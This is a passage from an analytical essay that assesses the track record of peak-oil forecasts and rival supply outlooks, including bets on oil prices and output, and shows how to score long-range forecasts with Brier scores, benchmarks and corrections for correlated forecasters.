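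Tierney gives the result of the bet in *Economic Optimism?* (Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, 2010). Oil averaged just under $80 in 2010, or about $71 in 2005 dollars. Simmons had died that August, and the colleagues handling his affairs agreed that he had lost. Simmons's friend Steve Andrews called it "a bet too far" but said Simmons had been right to expect more expensive oil.

Simmons was wrong by a wide margin. Even at its 2008 peak, the oil price was $55 short of $200 before adjusting for inflation, so he would have lost even if the bet had been on the highest daily price instead of the 2010 average.

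Accepting the bet at even odds, the terms Econlib gives, was also strange. Hamilton found that oil prices behave much like a random walk, so the best forecast is the current price and the typical error grows with the square root of time. The standard deviation was about 15% a quarter, measured in logarithms, which grows to about 67% over the roughly 19 quarters to the middle of 2010. A rise from $65 to $200 is 112% on the same scale, or 1.7 standard deviations, and a rise at least that large has a probability of about 5%. Someone who knew nothing about oil fields would therefore have wanted odds of about 19 to 1 to bet on a rise to $200. In Econbrowser's *The PR of PO* (2005), a critic noted that anyone who believed the forecast could have wagered many millions on it, and doubted that $5,000 meant much to Simmons.

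David Murphy of the website The Oil Drum objected that the bet was faulty because many things besides depletion affect prices, according to Knowledge Problem's *Julian Simon and John Tierney Were Just Lucky, He Guesses*. The objection is correct and would have applied equally if Simmons had won because of a war in the Gulf. Tierney admitted that he knew little about Saudi production and was following Simon's rule of betting against predictions of scarcity.

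In Scientific American's *In defense of doom and gloom in an oil-price bet*, Philip Yam replied that even if the odds of having reached peak oil are low, the consequences are serious enough to justify caution. Like Hirsch's argument, this is a sensible case for preparing, but it does not defend the bet. Someone who sees a 10% chance of disaster should buy insurance but refuse to bet on the disaster at even odds. By accepting the bet, Simmons implied that he thought $200 oil was more likely than not.

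The bet tested that belief about the price, and its result is much weaker evidence about when production would peak. Suppose Simmons thought he had a 60% chance of winning, while his chance under the random walk was 5%. His loss then had a probability of 40% on his view and 95% under the random walk, so it favours the random walk by a factor of about 2.4. That is useful but modest evidence. The return of growth in world output after 2011 is much stronger evidence against the forecasts than Simmons's loss of $5,000.

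## How the rival forecasts did

The early peak dates failed, but the rival forecasts from government agencies, oil companies and consultants were not necessarily accurate. Boyle and Bentley listed six forecasts for 2020 by groups that expected no peak before then, and judged them less realistic than the forecasts of an early peak. Crude output set a new record in 2025, so the six groups were right that the peak would not come before 2020.

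The quantities they forecast were less accurate. World output of all liquids was about 100 Mb/d in 2019 and about 94 in 2020, when the pandemic cut demand. Both figures are estimates that add roughly 5 Mb/d of biofuels, synthetic fuels and refinery gains to the Energy Institute's totals. A plus sign in the table means the forecast was too high.

| Forecaster | Published | Forecast for 2020 (Mb/d) | Error against 2019 | Error against 2020 |
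|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Energy Council | 1998 | 90 | −10 | −4 |
| IEA | 2000 | 103 | +3 | +9 |
| US Department of Energy | 2002 | 109 | +9 | +15 |
| Shell | 2002 | 100 | 0 | +6 |
| European Union study | 2003 | 102 | +2 | +8 |
| ExxonMobil | 2004 | 114 | +14 | +20 |

The 2019 comparison is fairer, since nobody could have predicted the date of a pandemic two decades ahead. Against 2019, the average error was about 6 Mb/d, and the mean of the six forecasts was only 3% too high. But the choice of year matters a lot for individual forecasters. The World Energy Council had the second-largest error against 2019 and the smallest against 2020.

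The early-peak forecasters did much worse. In 2003 Campbell and the Uppsala group expected supply to fall about 25 Mb/d short of demand by 2020. Campbell's 2008 model implied production of about 64 Mb/d in 2019, but the world produced about 95 Mb/d of crude oil and natural gas liquids that year. The error of 31 Mb/d, only eleven years ahead, was more than twice ExxonMobil's.

Some analysts forecast a later peak. Germany's federal geological institute gave 2017, the consultancy PFC Energy gave 2018, and Pierre-René Bauquis, formerly of Total, gave 2020 at 95 Mb/d. All three forecasts have failed. Richard Miller, who built an unofficial field-by-field model at BP, gave 2025, which nobody can yet rule out. Miller had noticed that his date kept moving later because companies took longer to develop their discoveries than he had assumed.

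### Errors that cancelled out

The IEA's forecast was close to the total in the table only because other liquids made up for a shortfall in conventional oil. Boyle and Bentley list its 103 Mb/d as conventional oil, including natural gas liquids. The comparable figure for 2019 is under 88 Mb/d, which excludes the 7.4 Mb/d that American output gained between 2008 and 2019, mostly from tight oil. The forecast was therefore at least 15 Mb/d too high for its own category. The European study came within 2 Mb/d of the total, but it assumed that ultimate recovery of conventional oil would reach 4,500 Gb by 2030, a figure that Boyle and Bentley called extraordinarily high.

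The IEA was especially wrong about Saudi Arabia. For years it projected world oil demand, subtracted what other producers could supply, and assumed that the Middle East would provide the rest. Resilience's *An analysis of World Energy Outlook 2012* shows that the agency's long-range projection for Saudi output fell from 22.5 Mb/d in the 2004 Outlook to 11.4 Mb/d in the 2012 edition.

*Oil projections in retrospect* (Wachtmeister, Henke and Höök, 2018) measured such errors in the IEA's annual outlooks from 2000 to 2016. The table gives the average error five years ahead, ignoring direction.

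| Quantity projected | Average error after five years |
|---|---|
| World oil supply | 4% |
| Supply from outside OPEC | 4.8% |
| OPEC supply | 8.9% |
| Unconventional oil | 37% |
| Oil price | 37% |

The IEA projected the world total most accurately because it tended to expect too much from OPEC and, in later years, too little from American tight oil, and these errors offset each other. For example, if it projected 38 Mb/d from OPEC and 5 from unconventional sources, and the true figures were 35 and 8, each projection would be off by 3 Mb/d but the total would be right.

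An error of 4% is also less impressive than it sounds. Output of liquid fuels grew by about 1% a year between 2005 and 2014, so someone who assumed no growth would have been wrong by about 5% after five years.

The official forecasters disagree about oil demand even one year ahead. According to the Baker Institute's *What's Happening to Oil Market Forecasts?*, OPEC expected demand to grow by 2.2 Mb/d in 2023, the IEA by 1.9 and the US government's EIA by 1.1. OPEC was closest, but its forecast for 2022 had been the least accurate of the three, so its result in 2023 is weak evidence of skill.

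### The $100,000 challenge to CERA

In January 2008 CERA, the consultancy that expected no peak before 2030, said that the world's capacity to produce oil could rise from about 91 Mb/d in 2007 to 112 Mb/d in 2017. It had also calculated that output from existing fields was declining by 4.5% a year, so companies had to add almost 4 Mb/d of new production each year to keep total output level. Steve Andrews and Randy Udall, co-founders of ASPO's sister organisation ASPO-USA, thought the two claims were incompatible. They offered to bet $10,000 against the forecast and called the wager "a sure thing".

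Colleagues asked to join, and one investor offered to double the pool. On 6 February, eleven people, including Simmons and Laherrère, challenged CERA to a $100,000 bet, according to Resilience's *Group bets $100,000 against CERA supply forecast* (2008). ASPO-USA supported the bet but put up no money, and the group promised to give any winnings to a non-profit.

Outsiders cannot easily measure capacity, so the group converted the forecast into production. The world was producing about 87 Mb/d with a capacity of 91. If the same ratio held in 2017, production would be

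$$112 \times \frac{87}{91} \approx 107\ \text{Mb/d}$$

The challengers would win if output did not exceed that level.

*Peak and ye shall find*, an editorial in the trade magazine World Oil, called the bet a publicity stunt and objected that the terms did not define "oil" and that the ratio of production to capacity had varied widely over the previous six years. Both objections were reasonable. For example, the 87 Mb/d included biofuels, but CERA's capacity figure did not. Resilience's *CERA's productive capacity ruse* (2008) puts output without biofuels at 85.7 Mb/d, which would lower the threshold to 105.5 Mb/d.

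More seriously, CERA's definition of capacity made its forecast hard to test. Capacity meant the most that producers could sustain without interference from politics or temporary interruptions, and CERA credited Iraq with almost 3 Mb/d in 2007, far more than Iraq was producing. If output fell short in 2017, CERA could say that the capacity existed but nobody had needed it, a defence the Resilience commentary predicted.

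According to *Some Q&A about that $100,000 CERA bet* (Andrews, 2008), CERA had not replied by 11 February. It does not seem to have accepted later. World Oil and Resilience had both expected it to refuse.

CERA would have lost money on the bet. World output of all liquids in 2017 was about 98 Mb/d, some 9 Mb/d below the 107 Mb/d threshold. At the bet's ratio of output to capacity, that corresponds to a capacity of about 102.5 Mb/d instead of 112. World supply later passed the threshold and was about 108.3 Mb/d in October 2025, almost eight years after the deadline.

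But the challengers' own forecast was wrong. They believed output would "soon peak, plateau and decline", and Udall said a peak was near. Instead, output grew by about 11 Mb/d in ten years, as much as Andrews said it had grown in the previous ten. CERA's forecast, converted to production, was 9 Mb/d too high, while a forecast of constant output at 87 Mb/d would have been 11 Mb/d too low.

The challengers could win even if they were wrong about the peak, because every outcome below 107 Mb/d counted in their favour, including uninterrupted growth to 106. A bet that output in 2017 would be no higher than in 2007 would have tested their belief, and they would have lost it.

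Andrews also cited oil executives to show how extreme CERA's number was. James Mulva, the head of ConocoPhillips, did not expect output ever to exceed 100 Mb/d, and Christophe de Margerie of Total called that level optimistic. Both were much closer than CERA for 2017, but they mistook a difficult decade for a lasting limit, and the world was using more than 104 Mb/d by 2025.

Other forecasts from ASPO's side had larger errors over a much shorter period. Resilience's *Staking Out the Middle Ground* (2009) reports that the Uppsala group's reference forecast showed output falling to about 77 Mb/d in 2010 and declining for much of the next decade. The writer, who belonged to ASPO-USA's circle, did not believe the forecast. Output of all liquids in 2010 was 88.1 Mb/d, and biofuels and refinery gains account for less than half of the difference.

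### Lynch's forecasts and the price of oil

Lynch had argued since the 1990s that forecasters underestimated supply, and his forecast of no visible peak has not failed. In *Lessons of an Oil Market Analyst* (Lynch, 2019), he recalls pointing out in a 1990 paper that forecasters had repeatedly and wrongly predicted an early peak for developing countries outside OPEC. He found the same pattern in the IEA's later projections for the former Soviet Union. Several editions projected a brief rise in output followed by a decline, but output kept growing.

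These examples fit the errors that Wachtmeister and colleagues found. Official forecasters overestimated OPEC's production and missed growth elsewhere, so Lynch was right that they were too pessimistic about many countries, even when their world totals were too high.

Lynch's best-known success was his oil price forecast. In 2014 the Department of Energy compared several long-range forecasts, and his was so far below the others that people joked about it. The price then fell by half. He had reasoned that no mineral had stayed above its historical average price for long, and that wars and disruptions explained much of the high price of the 2000s.

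He was right about the direction, but he still expected oil to cost about twice its historical average. He also chose which forecast to recall, and his article mentions none of his misses. Scoring him fairly would require all his published forecasts.

Forecasters who expected plentiful oil had no special ability to predict prices, and neither did economists in general. Lynch reports that around 1980, ten computer models at a Stanford forum projected an average price of $160 a barrel for 2000, in 2015 dollars. The actual price was roughly a quarter of that. The IEA's average error of 37% over five years is also large, although errors at least that big would be expected under Hamilton's random walk.

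Smil made a more modest forecast in 2006, which he repeats in IEEE Spectrum. He expected conventional oil to become less important to the world's energy supply, but very large volumes of oil from all sources to remain on the market until 2050. This has held so far, but it was much easier to get right than a numerical forecast, because output could have fallen by a tenth without contradicting it.

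### The UK review of 2009

In 2009 the UK Energy Research Centre (UKERC) completed a review of more than 500 studies. It concluded that a peak in conventional oil before 2030 "appears likely" and that there was "a significant risk of a peak before 2020". It called the assumptions behind forecasts of a peak after 2030 "at best optimistic and at worst implausible".

One of the main report's supporting papers was more confident. In *Comparison of global oil supply forecasts* (2009), Bentley, Miller and colleagues examined fourteen forecasts, nine of which had a peak before 2030. They called a peak before 2030 "very likely" and one before 2020 "probable". Bentley and Miller also worked on the main report, so the difference probably reflects the views of their co-authors or reviewers.

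How either judgement scores depends on whether tight oil counts as conventional. UKERC included crude oil, condensate and natural gas liquids in that category but excluded "shale oil", which in 2009 usually meant oil made by heating rock. Tight oil is chemically crude oil, so it fits the category, but readers could exclude it because it is also called shale oil.

If tight oil counts as conventional, output reached a record in 2025 and did not peak before 2020, so calling a peak by then "probable" was wrong. "Significant risk" is harder to fault, because a risk can be real and still not come about, and UKERC gave no percentage. If tight oil does not count, crude output has been nearly flat since 2005 while natural gas liquids have grown, and small data revisions could move the year of highest output to either side of 2020. The claim about 2030 remains open under either definition.

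UKERC estimated that output from all producing fields was shrinking by at least 4% a year, so the industry had to add about 3 Mb/d annually, the equivalent of a new Saudi Arabia every three years. It expected this to be "extremely challenging".

If the 4% rate was right and continued, the fields that produced 73.1 Mb/d of crude in 2009 would have produced only 38 Mb/d in 2025. Actual output was 85.8 Mb/d, so newer projects would have supplied about 48 Mb/d, more than half the total. The decline estimate may well have been sound, but it did not show that companies would fail to replace the lost output. Lynch notes that President Carter said "Obviously, this cannot continue" in 1977 after making the same comparison, also with a new Saudi Arabia every three years.

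### Current outlooks and peak demand

The IEA now publishes scenarios based on different government policies, and states in *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage* (2025) that none of them "is a forecast". This is reasonable, because nobody can predict policy well, but it makes the agency's accuracy hard to judge. If demand differs from a scenario, the IEA can say that governments did not follow the assumed policies.

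In its main scenario, the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2019* projected that oil demand would rise from 97 Mb/d in 2018 by about 1 Mb/d a year until 2025, which implies about 103 Mb/d in 2024. The agency's later figure for 2024 is 100 Mb/d. The pandemic explains much of the shortfall.

In the 2025 edition, the result depended heavily on policy:

- Under the Current Policies Scenario, which counts only measures already in law or in force, Argus Media's *IEA's WEO brings back no-peak oil scenario* (2025) reports that demand reaches 105 Mb/d in 2035 and 113 in 2050.
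- Under the Stated Policies Scenario, which adds firmly developed plans, demand peaks around 2030, according to Carbon Brief's *IEA: Fossil-fuel use will peak before 2030* (2025).

AGSI, a research institute on the Gulf states, points out that commentators who concluded the IEA had abandoned its view that oil demand would peak by 2030 were comparing two different scenarios. The IEA had dropped its Current Policies scenario after 2019 and revived it under pressure from the Trump administration. OPEC expects demand to grow even more, to 123 Mb/d by mid-century. The EIA expects US crude output to reach a record in 2026.

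The war with Iran has changed the IEA's short-term forecasts of oil demand much more than its long-term ones. In May 2026 the IEA expected world demand to fall by 0.42 Mb/d that year, according to Frontier Africa Reports' *Global Oil Demand to Fall 420,000 Barrels in 2026, says IEA*. In its August report it expected a fall of 1.6 Mb/d. Yet the main scenarios in its 2026 outlook changed little, according to Carbon Brief's report on that edition (2026). The IEA added a case in which governments respond to the crisis by cutting their dependence on imported fuel. That response could reduce oil demand by over 4% by 2035, according to The Jerusalem Post.

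A peak in demand would differ from the supply peak that Campbell and Hirsch predicted. Suppose output falls from 105 to 100 Mb/d, from a starting price of $70 a barrel. If the fields are running down, buyers compete for less oil. With the elasticity of 0.26 that Hamilton used for slower adjustment, the price rises to about $84, and producers have little spare capacity. If drivers have switched to electric cars instead, people want only 100 Mb/d at $70. Producers must then cut prices or shut in wells, and some oil they could have sold stays in the ground.

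The two causes can overlap. Years of expensive oil encourage people to buy electric cars, and demand may stay lower after the price falls. A war can have the same effect without any depletion. Samantha Gross of the Brookings Institution told Inside Climate News that the disruption in Iran was likely to hasten a long-term decline in demand.

The date of a peak therefore cannot show what caused it. Laherrère, Hall and Bentley put the limit for all liquids at around 2040 in their 2022 paper, *How much oil remains for the world to produce?* They note that their peaks roughly match those in the IEA's 2021 Stated Policies Scenario, where falling demand is the main cause. A fall in output starting around 2040 would support their estimate of the resource only if oil were expensive and producers were already pumping nearly all they could.

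## What the record teaches about judging confident long-range forecasts

Forecasters on both sides of the peak-oil debate made large errors, but comparing them by counting failures is unfair because some kinds of forecast can fail much sooner than others. Forecasters are also hard to score when they never said how confident they were, kept changing their dates or all worked from the same data.

### Early dates fail first

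A single later year of clearly higher output is enough to disprove a forecast that oil will peak in 2008, but nobody can be sure for decades that the forecast was right, because output has to stay below the 2008 level for good. American output stayed below its 1970 peak for almost half a century and then passed it in 2018.

By contrast, a forecast that oil output will not peak before 2030 is easier to confirm than to refute. Record output in 2030 would confirm it, but if output started falling in 2010, people could argue for decades about whether it would recover. Bentley and colleagues noted in 2009 that pessimistic supply forecasts fail sooner than optimistic ones, and that the optimists had often been wrong too.

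The result therefore depends on when someone scores the forecasts. Seven forecasters on Hirsch's list gave a latest possible year for the peak. With a margin of 1 Mb/d, none had failed by the end of 2009, five had by 2012 and all seven had by 2025. Early statistics can delay the verdict further. Resilience's *What the new 2011 EIA oil supply data shows* reported that crude output grew only 0.5% between 2005 and 2011, so a peak in 2005 still looked possible. The next annual figure, a record 75.6 Mb/d for 2012 in EIA's *Middle East leads global crude oil and condensate production* (2013), made a 2005 peak very hard to defend.

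A fairer test would be to ask all forecasters the same question about the same date, such as whether the EIA's figure for crude oil and condensate will be higher in 2015 than in 2005. This provides a resolution criterion, a rule fixed in advance for which data would show a forecast right or wrong. The criterion should name a published series, because the standard statistics have no separate figure for Campbell's "regular conventional oil".

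Even vague forecasts can sometimes be scored. In 2006 a peak-oil writer told an Australian Senate inquiry that falling world output would be "self-evident by 2010". The writer thought this was conservative at the time, but admitted in Resilience's *Looking in the rear view mirror* (2011) that it "clearly" had not happened. "Self-evident" has no exact meaning, but output was rising, so the forecast was wrong on any reasonable reading.

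### Turning words into scores

The Brier score measures how far a stated probability was from the outcome:

$$B = (p-x)^2$$

Here *p* is the probability, and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A claim made with 95% confidence scores 0.0025 if it comes true and 0.9025 if it fails. A 50% claim scores 0.25 either way.

Most of the peak-oil forecasters gave no probabilities, so the scorer has to guess them from the wording. The table scores three statements on whether crude output, including tight oil, would peak before 2020. It did not, so *x* is 0. The scorer inferred all the percentages in the table.

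| Statement | Cautious reading | Score | Confident reading | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campbell, 2008: output peaks in 2008 | 60% | 0.36 | 95% | 0.90 |
| Bentley and colleagues, 2009: a peak before 2020 is "probable" | 55% | 0.30 | 80% | 0.64 |
| UKERC, 2009: "a significant risk" of a peak before 2020 | 10% | 0.01 | 50% | 0.25 |

Campbell comes last whether the scorer reads everyone cautiously or everyone confidently. But Campbell read cautiously scores better than Bentley and colleagues read confidently. UKERC does at least as well as a coin flip on both readings, partly because "significant risk" commits it to so little. A reader who took the phrase to mean 70% would give UKERC a score of 0.49.

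One question says little about a forecaster, so it is better to average over many. If someone gives every claim the same probability *p*, and a share *h* of the claims come true, the average score is

$$\bar{B} = h(1-p)^2 + (1-h)p^2$$

Forecasters get the best expected Brier score by stating a probability equal to their true hit rate. Someone who is always 95% confident must be right at least 73% of the time to score better than someone who always says 50%.

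In 1998, Campbell and Laherrère were right about the British and Norwegian peaks, but wrong about the Middle East's share of output and, for crude as a whole, about the world peak. If all four claims are treated as 95% confident, their average Brier score is 0.45; at 70%, it is 0.29. Both are worse than the 0.25 earned by giving every claim a 50% probability. Adding six more correct country forecasts at 95% would lower the average to 0.18, so the choice of questions can affect the score as much as the forecaster's skill does.

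### Scoring a forecast that keeps changing

A Project Syndicate commentary criticized peak-oil theorists for repeatedly postponing the peak without seriously asking why their earlier dates had failed. Postponement is easy to check by plotting the predicted year in every dated version of a forecast against the year of publication. A flat line means the forecaster kept to one date, while a line that rises by one year per year means the predicted peak was always the same number of years away.

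The table gives the slope of that line for five pairs of forecasts. It reads Campbell's "imminent" in 2018 as 2019.

| Forecaster and type of oil | Earlier version | Later version | Years postponed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campbell, first two studies | 1995, published 1991 | 2005, published 1995 | 2.5 |
| Campbell, conventional | 2005, published 1995 | 2005, published 2009 | 0 |
| Campbell, all categories | 2008, published 2008 | 2019, published 2018 | 1.1 |
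| Laherrère, all liquids | 2010, published 2005 | 2040, published 2022 | 1.8 |
| Deffeyes, world oil | 2005, published 2001 | 2005, published 2009 | 0 |

The complaint fits three of the five rows. Campbell gave the same peak date for conventional oil in 2009 as in 1995, though the definition had become somewhat narrower. A date that stays the same isn't necessarily accurate. Deffeyes predicted that oil would peak on 24 November 2005 and later, according to Resilience, corrected the date to 16 December. He kept to 2005 even as it became less plausible.

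The plot should include every version of a forecast, because comparing only two can hide a lot of movement. Campbell's newsletter, for instance, changed its peak date for all categories three times in about a year. The plot should also include optimistic forecasts such as the IEA's. In 2004 the IEA forecast output of 121 Mb/d in 2030, and it cut that figure by more than 20 Mb/d over the next few editions.

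Changing a forecast is often a good sign. In the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, the best forecasters spent more time updating their forecasts, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. A scoring method should reward updating but still count the earlier mistake, which it can do by averaging the scores of all versions, weighted by how long each one stood.

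Suppose a forecaster in 2005 gives a 5% chance that output will be higher in 2015, keeps to that for five years, then says 50% for two years and 95% for the last three. Output does rise, so the forecaster's average score is 0.50. Someone who stayed at 5% throughout would score 0.90. Counting only the last version would give the first forecaster an almost perfect 0.0025, although anyone who relied on the forecast before 2010 would have been misled.

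### A simple benchmark

A forecaster who has studied oil fields for years should do better than a simple rule that requires no knowledge of them, such as predicting every year that world crude output will be higher in ten years. That rule was correct for all 27 starting years from 1989 to 2015. Campbell's 2008 model implied the opposite, with output in the category it covered falling from 81 Mb/d to about 65 Mb/d by 2018. If both predictions are assigned 95% confidence, the rule's Brier score is 0.0025 and Campbell's is 0.9025, where lower is better.

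The rule did much worse before that, failing for six of the seven starting years from 1973 to 1979 because high prices cut demand. According to the EIA, crude output was 55.7 Mb/d in 1973 and 54.0 Mb/d in 1985. Oil and Energy Trends' *Crude Oil Production* (2016), which also counts natural gas liquids, shows output falling from 63.2 Mb/d to 57.7 Mb/d in the first half of the 1980s.

Someone using the rule in 1998 could have tested it on the starting years from 1973 to 1987 and found it right in nine cases out of fifteen. That supports a probability of about 60%, which scores 0.16 when the forecast comes true. The rule would still have beaten the confident forecasters, but by less than its later record suggests. The 60% is rough because all six failures came from one slump in demand.

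The rule is also useless for finding the peak. If output rises by 2% a year to a peak and then falls by 2% a year, the rule starts to fail about five years before the peak and goes on failing afterwards. Anyone who forecasts a turning point better than the rule does has shown some skill. In 1999 the rule gave a forecast of higher British output in 2009, while Campbell correctly expected a decline.

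### When many forecasters agree

By 2005 at least a dozen experts expected an early peak, but their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed because some of their forecasts relied on the same data. The 1995 Petroconsultants study and much of Campbell's and Laherrère's later work drew on one database, and the consultancy PFC Energy also used data from IHS, the database's later owner. The optimists' forecasts overlapped in a similar way. According to Bentley and colleagues, the IEA's 2000 outlook, a 2003 EIA study and the European Union study all relied on the US Geological Survey's 2000 assessment.

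Statistics offers a way to see how much this matters. If *n* forecasts have errors of the same typical size, and the correlation between any two errors is *ρ*, their average is only as accurate as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent forecasts. With a correlation of 0.5, twelve forecasters are worth fewer than two independent ones. Adding more barely helps, because the number can never exceed 1/*ρ*, or two in this case. Nobody has measured the correlation among the peak-oil forecasters, so 0.5 is only an illustration.

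The important question is whether the same mistake would affect every forecast. If a database leaves out future reserve growth, every forecast based on it will tend to be too early, even if each analyst does the arithmetic carefully. Deffeyes was somewhat more independent because he used only production figures, but he still assumed that output would peak when half the recoverable oil had been produced.

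### Warnings without a date

Hirsch called the date of the peak almost irrelevant, and based his 2005 warning on how long preparation would take. A warning like this still implies something about probability. If the chance of a peak is *f* each year, the chance of at least one in *T* years is

$$P = 1-(1-f)^T$$

An event with a 1% chance of happening each year has an 18% chance of happening within twenty years. On the rough figures used earlier, Hirsch's crash programme became worth starting at about that probability. A government that always acted at 18% would prepare unnecessarily about four times out of five, but its decisions could still be sensible.

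The lack of a peak between 2005 and 2025 is therefore weak evidence against someone who meant a 1% yearly risk, which implies an 82% chance of twenty years without a peak, but strong evidence against someone who meant 20%, which implies a chance of about 1%. A constant yearly risk is a simplification, because depletion should make a peak more likely over time. Even so, anyone who repeats that the peak "could come at any time" should say which of these risks they mean.

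The choice of scoring rule also affects warnings about rare disasters. The logarithmic score is −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Suppose one official gives a 1% chance of a peak within ten years, another gives 10%, and the peak comes. Their Brier scores are fairly close, at 0.98 and 0.81, but the first official's logarithmic score is twice as bad, at 4.6 compared with 2.3. The logarithmic score therefore does more to discourage people from dismissing a serious danger.

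A failed forecast can be a success if it led people to avoid the problem it predicted, as Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002) point out in *What Can History Teach Us?*, their review of long-term energy forecasts. Defenders of failed warnings sometimes make this argument, but it hardly applies to peak oil. No government started Hirsch's crash programme, and high prices and better drilling methods gave tight oil companies reasons to expand.

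### When "too early" means "wrong"

Oil is finite, so a forecaster can always claim to have been early instead of wrong. According to the Project Syndicate commentary, a prediction that oil will peak some day is "close to a tautology" and becomes useful only with details such as the timing and the pattern of decline.

How much it matters that a forecast was too early depends on what people did because of it. Hirsch thought preparation could take twenty years, so for a government planning that far ahead, a warning in 2005 would have been well timed if depletion had caused a peak in 2025. Simmons had five years to win his bet on the oil price, and he lost because his forecast was too early.

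An investor who built a synthetic fuel plant expecting oil output to peak in 2008 would be in more trouble, because output was still setting records 17 years later. At 5% interest, $1 billion spent on an idle plant in 2008 would have cost $2.3 billion by 2025, and the plant would have aged. Waiting would also have given the investor time to learn about tight oil.

A forecast is wrong for practical purposes if knowing the true date would have changed someone's decision. By that standard, Campbell's 2008 date was wrong for almost everyone who relied on it. But a household that bought a more efficient car lost nothing if it saved enough on fuel, at ordinary prices, to pay for the car.

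### How accurate long-range forecasts usually are

The failure of the peak-oil forecasts would be less remarkable if most forecasts over ten or twenty years failed as badly, but there is surprisingly little good evidence on whether they do. Muehlhauser (2019) looked for such evidence in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and commissioned a new study, but found it difficult to learn much from past forecasts.

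Several of the problems are familiar from peak oil. Most forecasters used vague terms, gave no probabilities and had little incentive to be accurate, and reviewers usually had no simple benchmark for comparison. Muehlhauser also found that most arguments for or against long-range forecasting rely on anecdotes about a few impressive successes or embarrassing failures.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has collected better evidence. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he scored experts' predictions about politics and economics, mostly over one to five years. Muehlhauser checked the figures and found that accuracy declined towards chance, but less than people suggest when they cite the book, as they often do, to show that accuracy falls to the level of chance after five years.

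Some of Tetlock's forecasters had also looked much further ahead. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored their forecasts in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 had estimated the probability that various countries would become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chances of border changes and secessions.

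Specialists in nuclear proliferation had an average Brier score of 0.034, compared with 0.057 for the other forecasters. They also beat a benchmark that used the true frequency of new nuclear powers, which nobody could have known in advance. When they gave a country more than a 50% chance, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others, so their warnings were not just habitual alarm. On borders, specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, a negligible difference. Errors also grew 2.5 times faster with time on borders than on proliferation.

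Tetlock and colleagues are cautious about these results because they had few forecasters, who spent only about a minute on each country, and had deliberately chosen things that change slowly. Still, the study is good evidence that some experts can forecast 25 years ahead, and that expertise can help on one question but not on a similar one. Campbell's record fits this, since his knowledge of geology helped his forecasts for the North Sea but not for Russia or the world.

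Averaging the forecasts helped most over 25 years, because many individual errors cancelled out. This supports consulting several forecasters, though averaging cannot remove an error they all share.

### What energy forecasters got wrong

Energy forecasters seldom review their old work, as Koomey, Craig and colleagues complained in *Improving Long-Range Energy Modeling* (2003). The existing reviews show large errors by people with no connection to ASPO. Craig and colleagues compared dozens of 1970s forecasts of US energy use in 2000 with the actual figure, 105 exajoules. Almost every forecast was too high. The forecasters had underestimated both how much Americans could improve efficiency after the oil shocks and how uncertain their own forecasts were.

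The US government's forecasts since 1994 have also had large errors. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022) reports an average error of 19% for American crude output and about 45% for the oil price. About two-thirds of the output projections were too low. The table shows the standard deviation of the errors.

| Years after the first projected year | US crude output | Oil price |
|---|---|---|
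| 1 | 6% | Factor of 1.2 |
| 5 | 16% | Factor of 1.9 |
| 10 | 21% | Factor of 2.2 |
| 15 | 21% | Factor of 1.7 |

After ten years, the oil price was often more than double or less than half what the EIA had projected. The error was smaller at fifteen years, but fewer editions are old enough to test that far ahead, so this does not mean that forecasting gets easier.

The IEA made comparable errors for the world. In 2000 it forecast that the world would produce 95.8 Mb/d of liquid fuels in 2010, at about $28 a barrel. Resilience's *Will the International Energy Agency's oil forecast be wrong again?* (2013) gives the actual figures as 87.1 Mb/d and almost $80. The output forecast was 10% too high, which is about as much as output grows in a typical decade, so a method with such errors cannot reliably distinguish a plateau from steady growth.

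It helps to know whether a forecast's error came from the model or its inputs, a question Lady (2010) raises about the EIA's projections in *Evaluating long term forecasts*. In 1979, for example, H. R. Warman of BP forecast that oil output outside the communist countries would peak in about 1985. Bentley and colleagues calculate that the same resource estimate gives a peak around 2000 once the fall in demand after the 1970s price shocks is included. Most of the fifteen-year difference therefore came from Warman's assumption about demand. That does not excuse the mistake, because anyone planning for 1985 needed the demand forecast to be right too.

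Craig and colleagues doubt that accuracy is the right standard. A model deserves high confidence only if the structure of what it describes stays constant, and economies keep changing, as later happened with tight oil. They consider a forecast successful if it helps planners, influences opinion or highlights an important trend. The Reuters columnist John Kemp similarly thinks long-range oil forecasts are worth making despite their poor record, because they show which assumptions matter most.

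These are good reasons to produce forecasts, but influence is a poor measure of a forecast's success. "The End of Cheap Oil" did extremely well by that measure, and it would have done equally well if it had persuaded people of something completely false. A forecast that output will peak in 2005 should be judged by whether output peaked that year. Forecasters who want credit for exploring possibilities should present several, with the assumptions behind each.

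### The case against generalising from one failed school

The peak-oil forecasters' lack of independence also limits what their failure can prove, which is one reason not to conclude from it that people who warn of shortages are always wrong. If twelve forecasters who shared data and methods count as only about two independent ones, their twelve failures count as only about two.

People also remember peak oil because it was famous and failed. A fair estimate of how often such warnings come true would need a list of resource forecasts chosen without knowing how they turned out. That list would have to include Campbell's dates for Britain and Norway, as well as Hubbert's date for the United States, which held for 48 years.

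The outcome also depended heavily on a technology that few people expected. Tetlock and colleagues tested their results by supposing that history had gone differently, for example that Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon, and checking whether the specialists still did better. A similar test for oil leaves out Canadian production and the growth in American production since 2008. World crude output is then nearly flat from 2005 to 2025, and people would still disagree about whether it peaked between 2005 and 2008.

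Campbell's forecast of a steady decline fails even with tight oil subtracted from production. That test favors the forecasters, because without tight oil, prices would have been higher and other producers would probably have pumped more. The unexpected growth of tight oil therefore explains much of the error in the peak dates, but the forecast of a steady decline would probably have been wrong anyway.

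The same surprise is a reason not to trust the optimists too much, since even Adelman and Lynch did not foresee where the extra oil would come from. A future forecast of scarcity could concern a resource with fewer substitutes, better data or less room for new techniques. The failure of the peak-oil forecasts is therefore only weak evidence against such a forecast, but it is a good reason to ask the forecaster for a probability, a deadline and a named data series.
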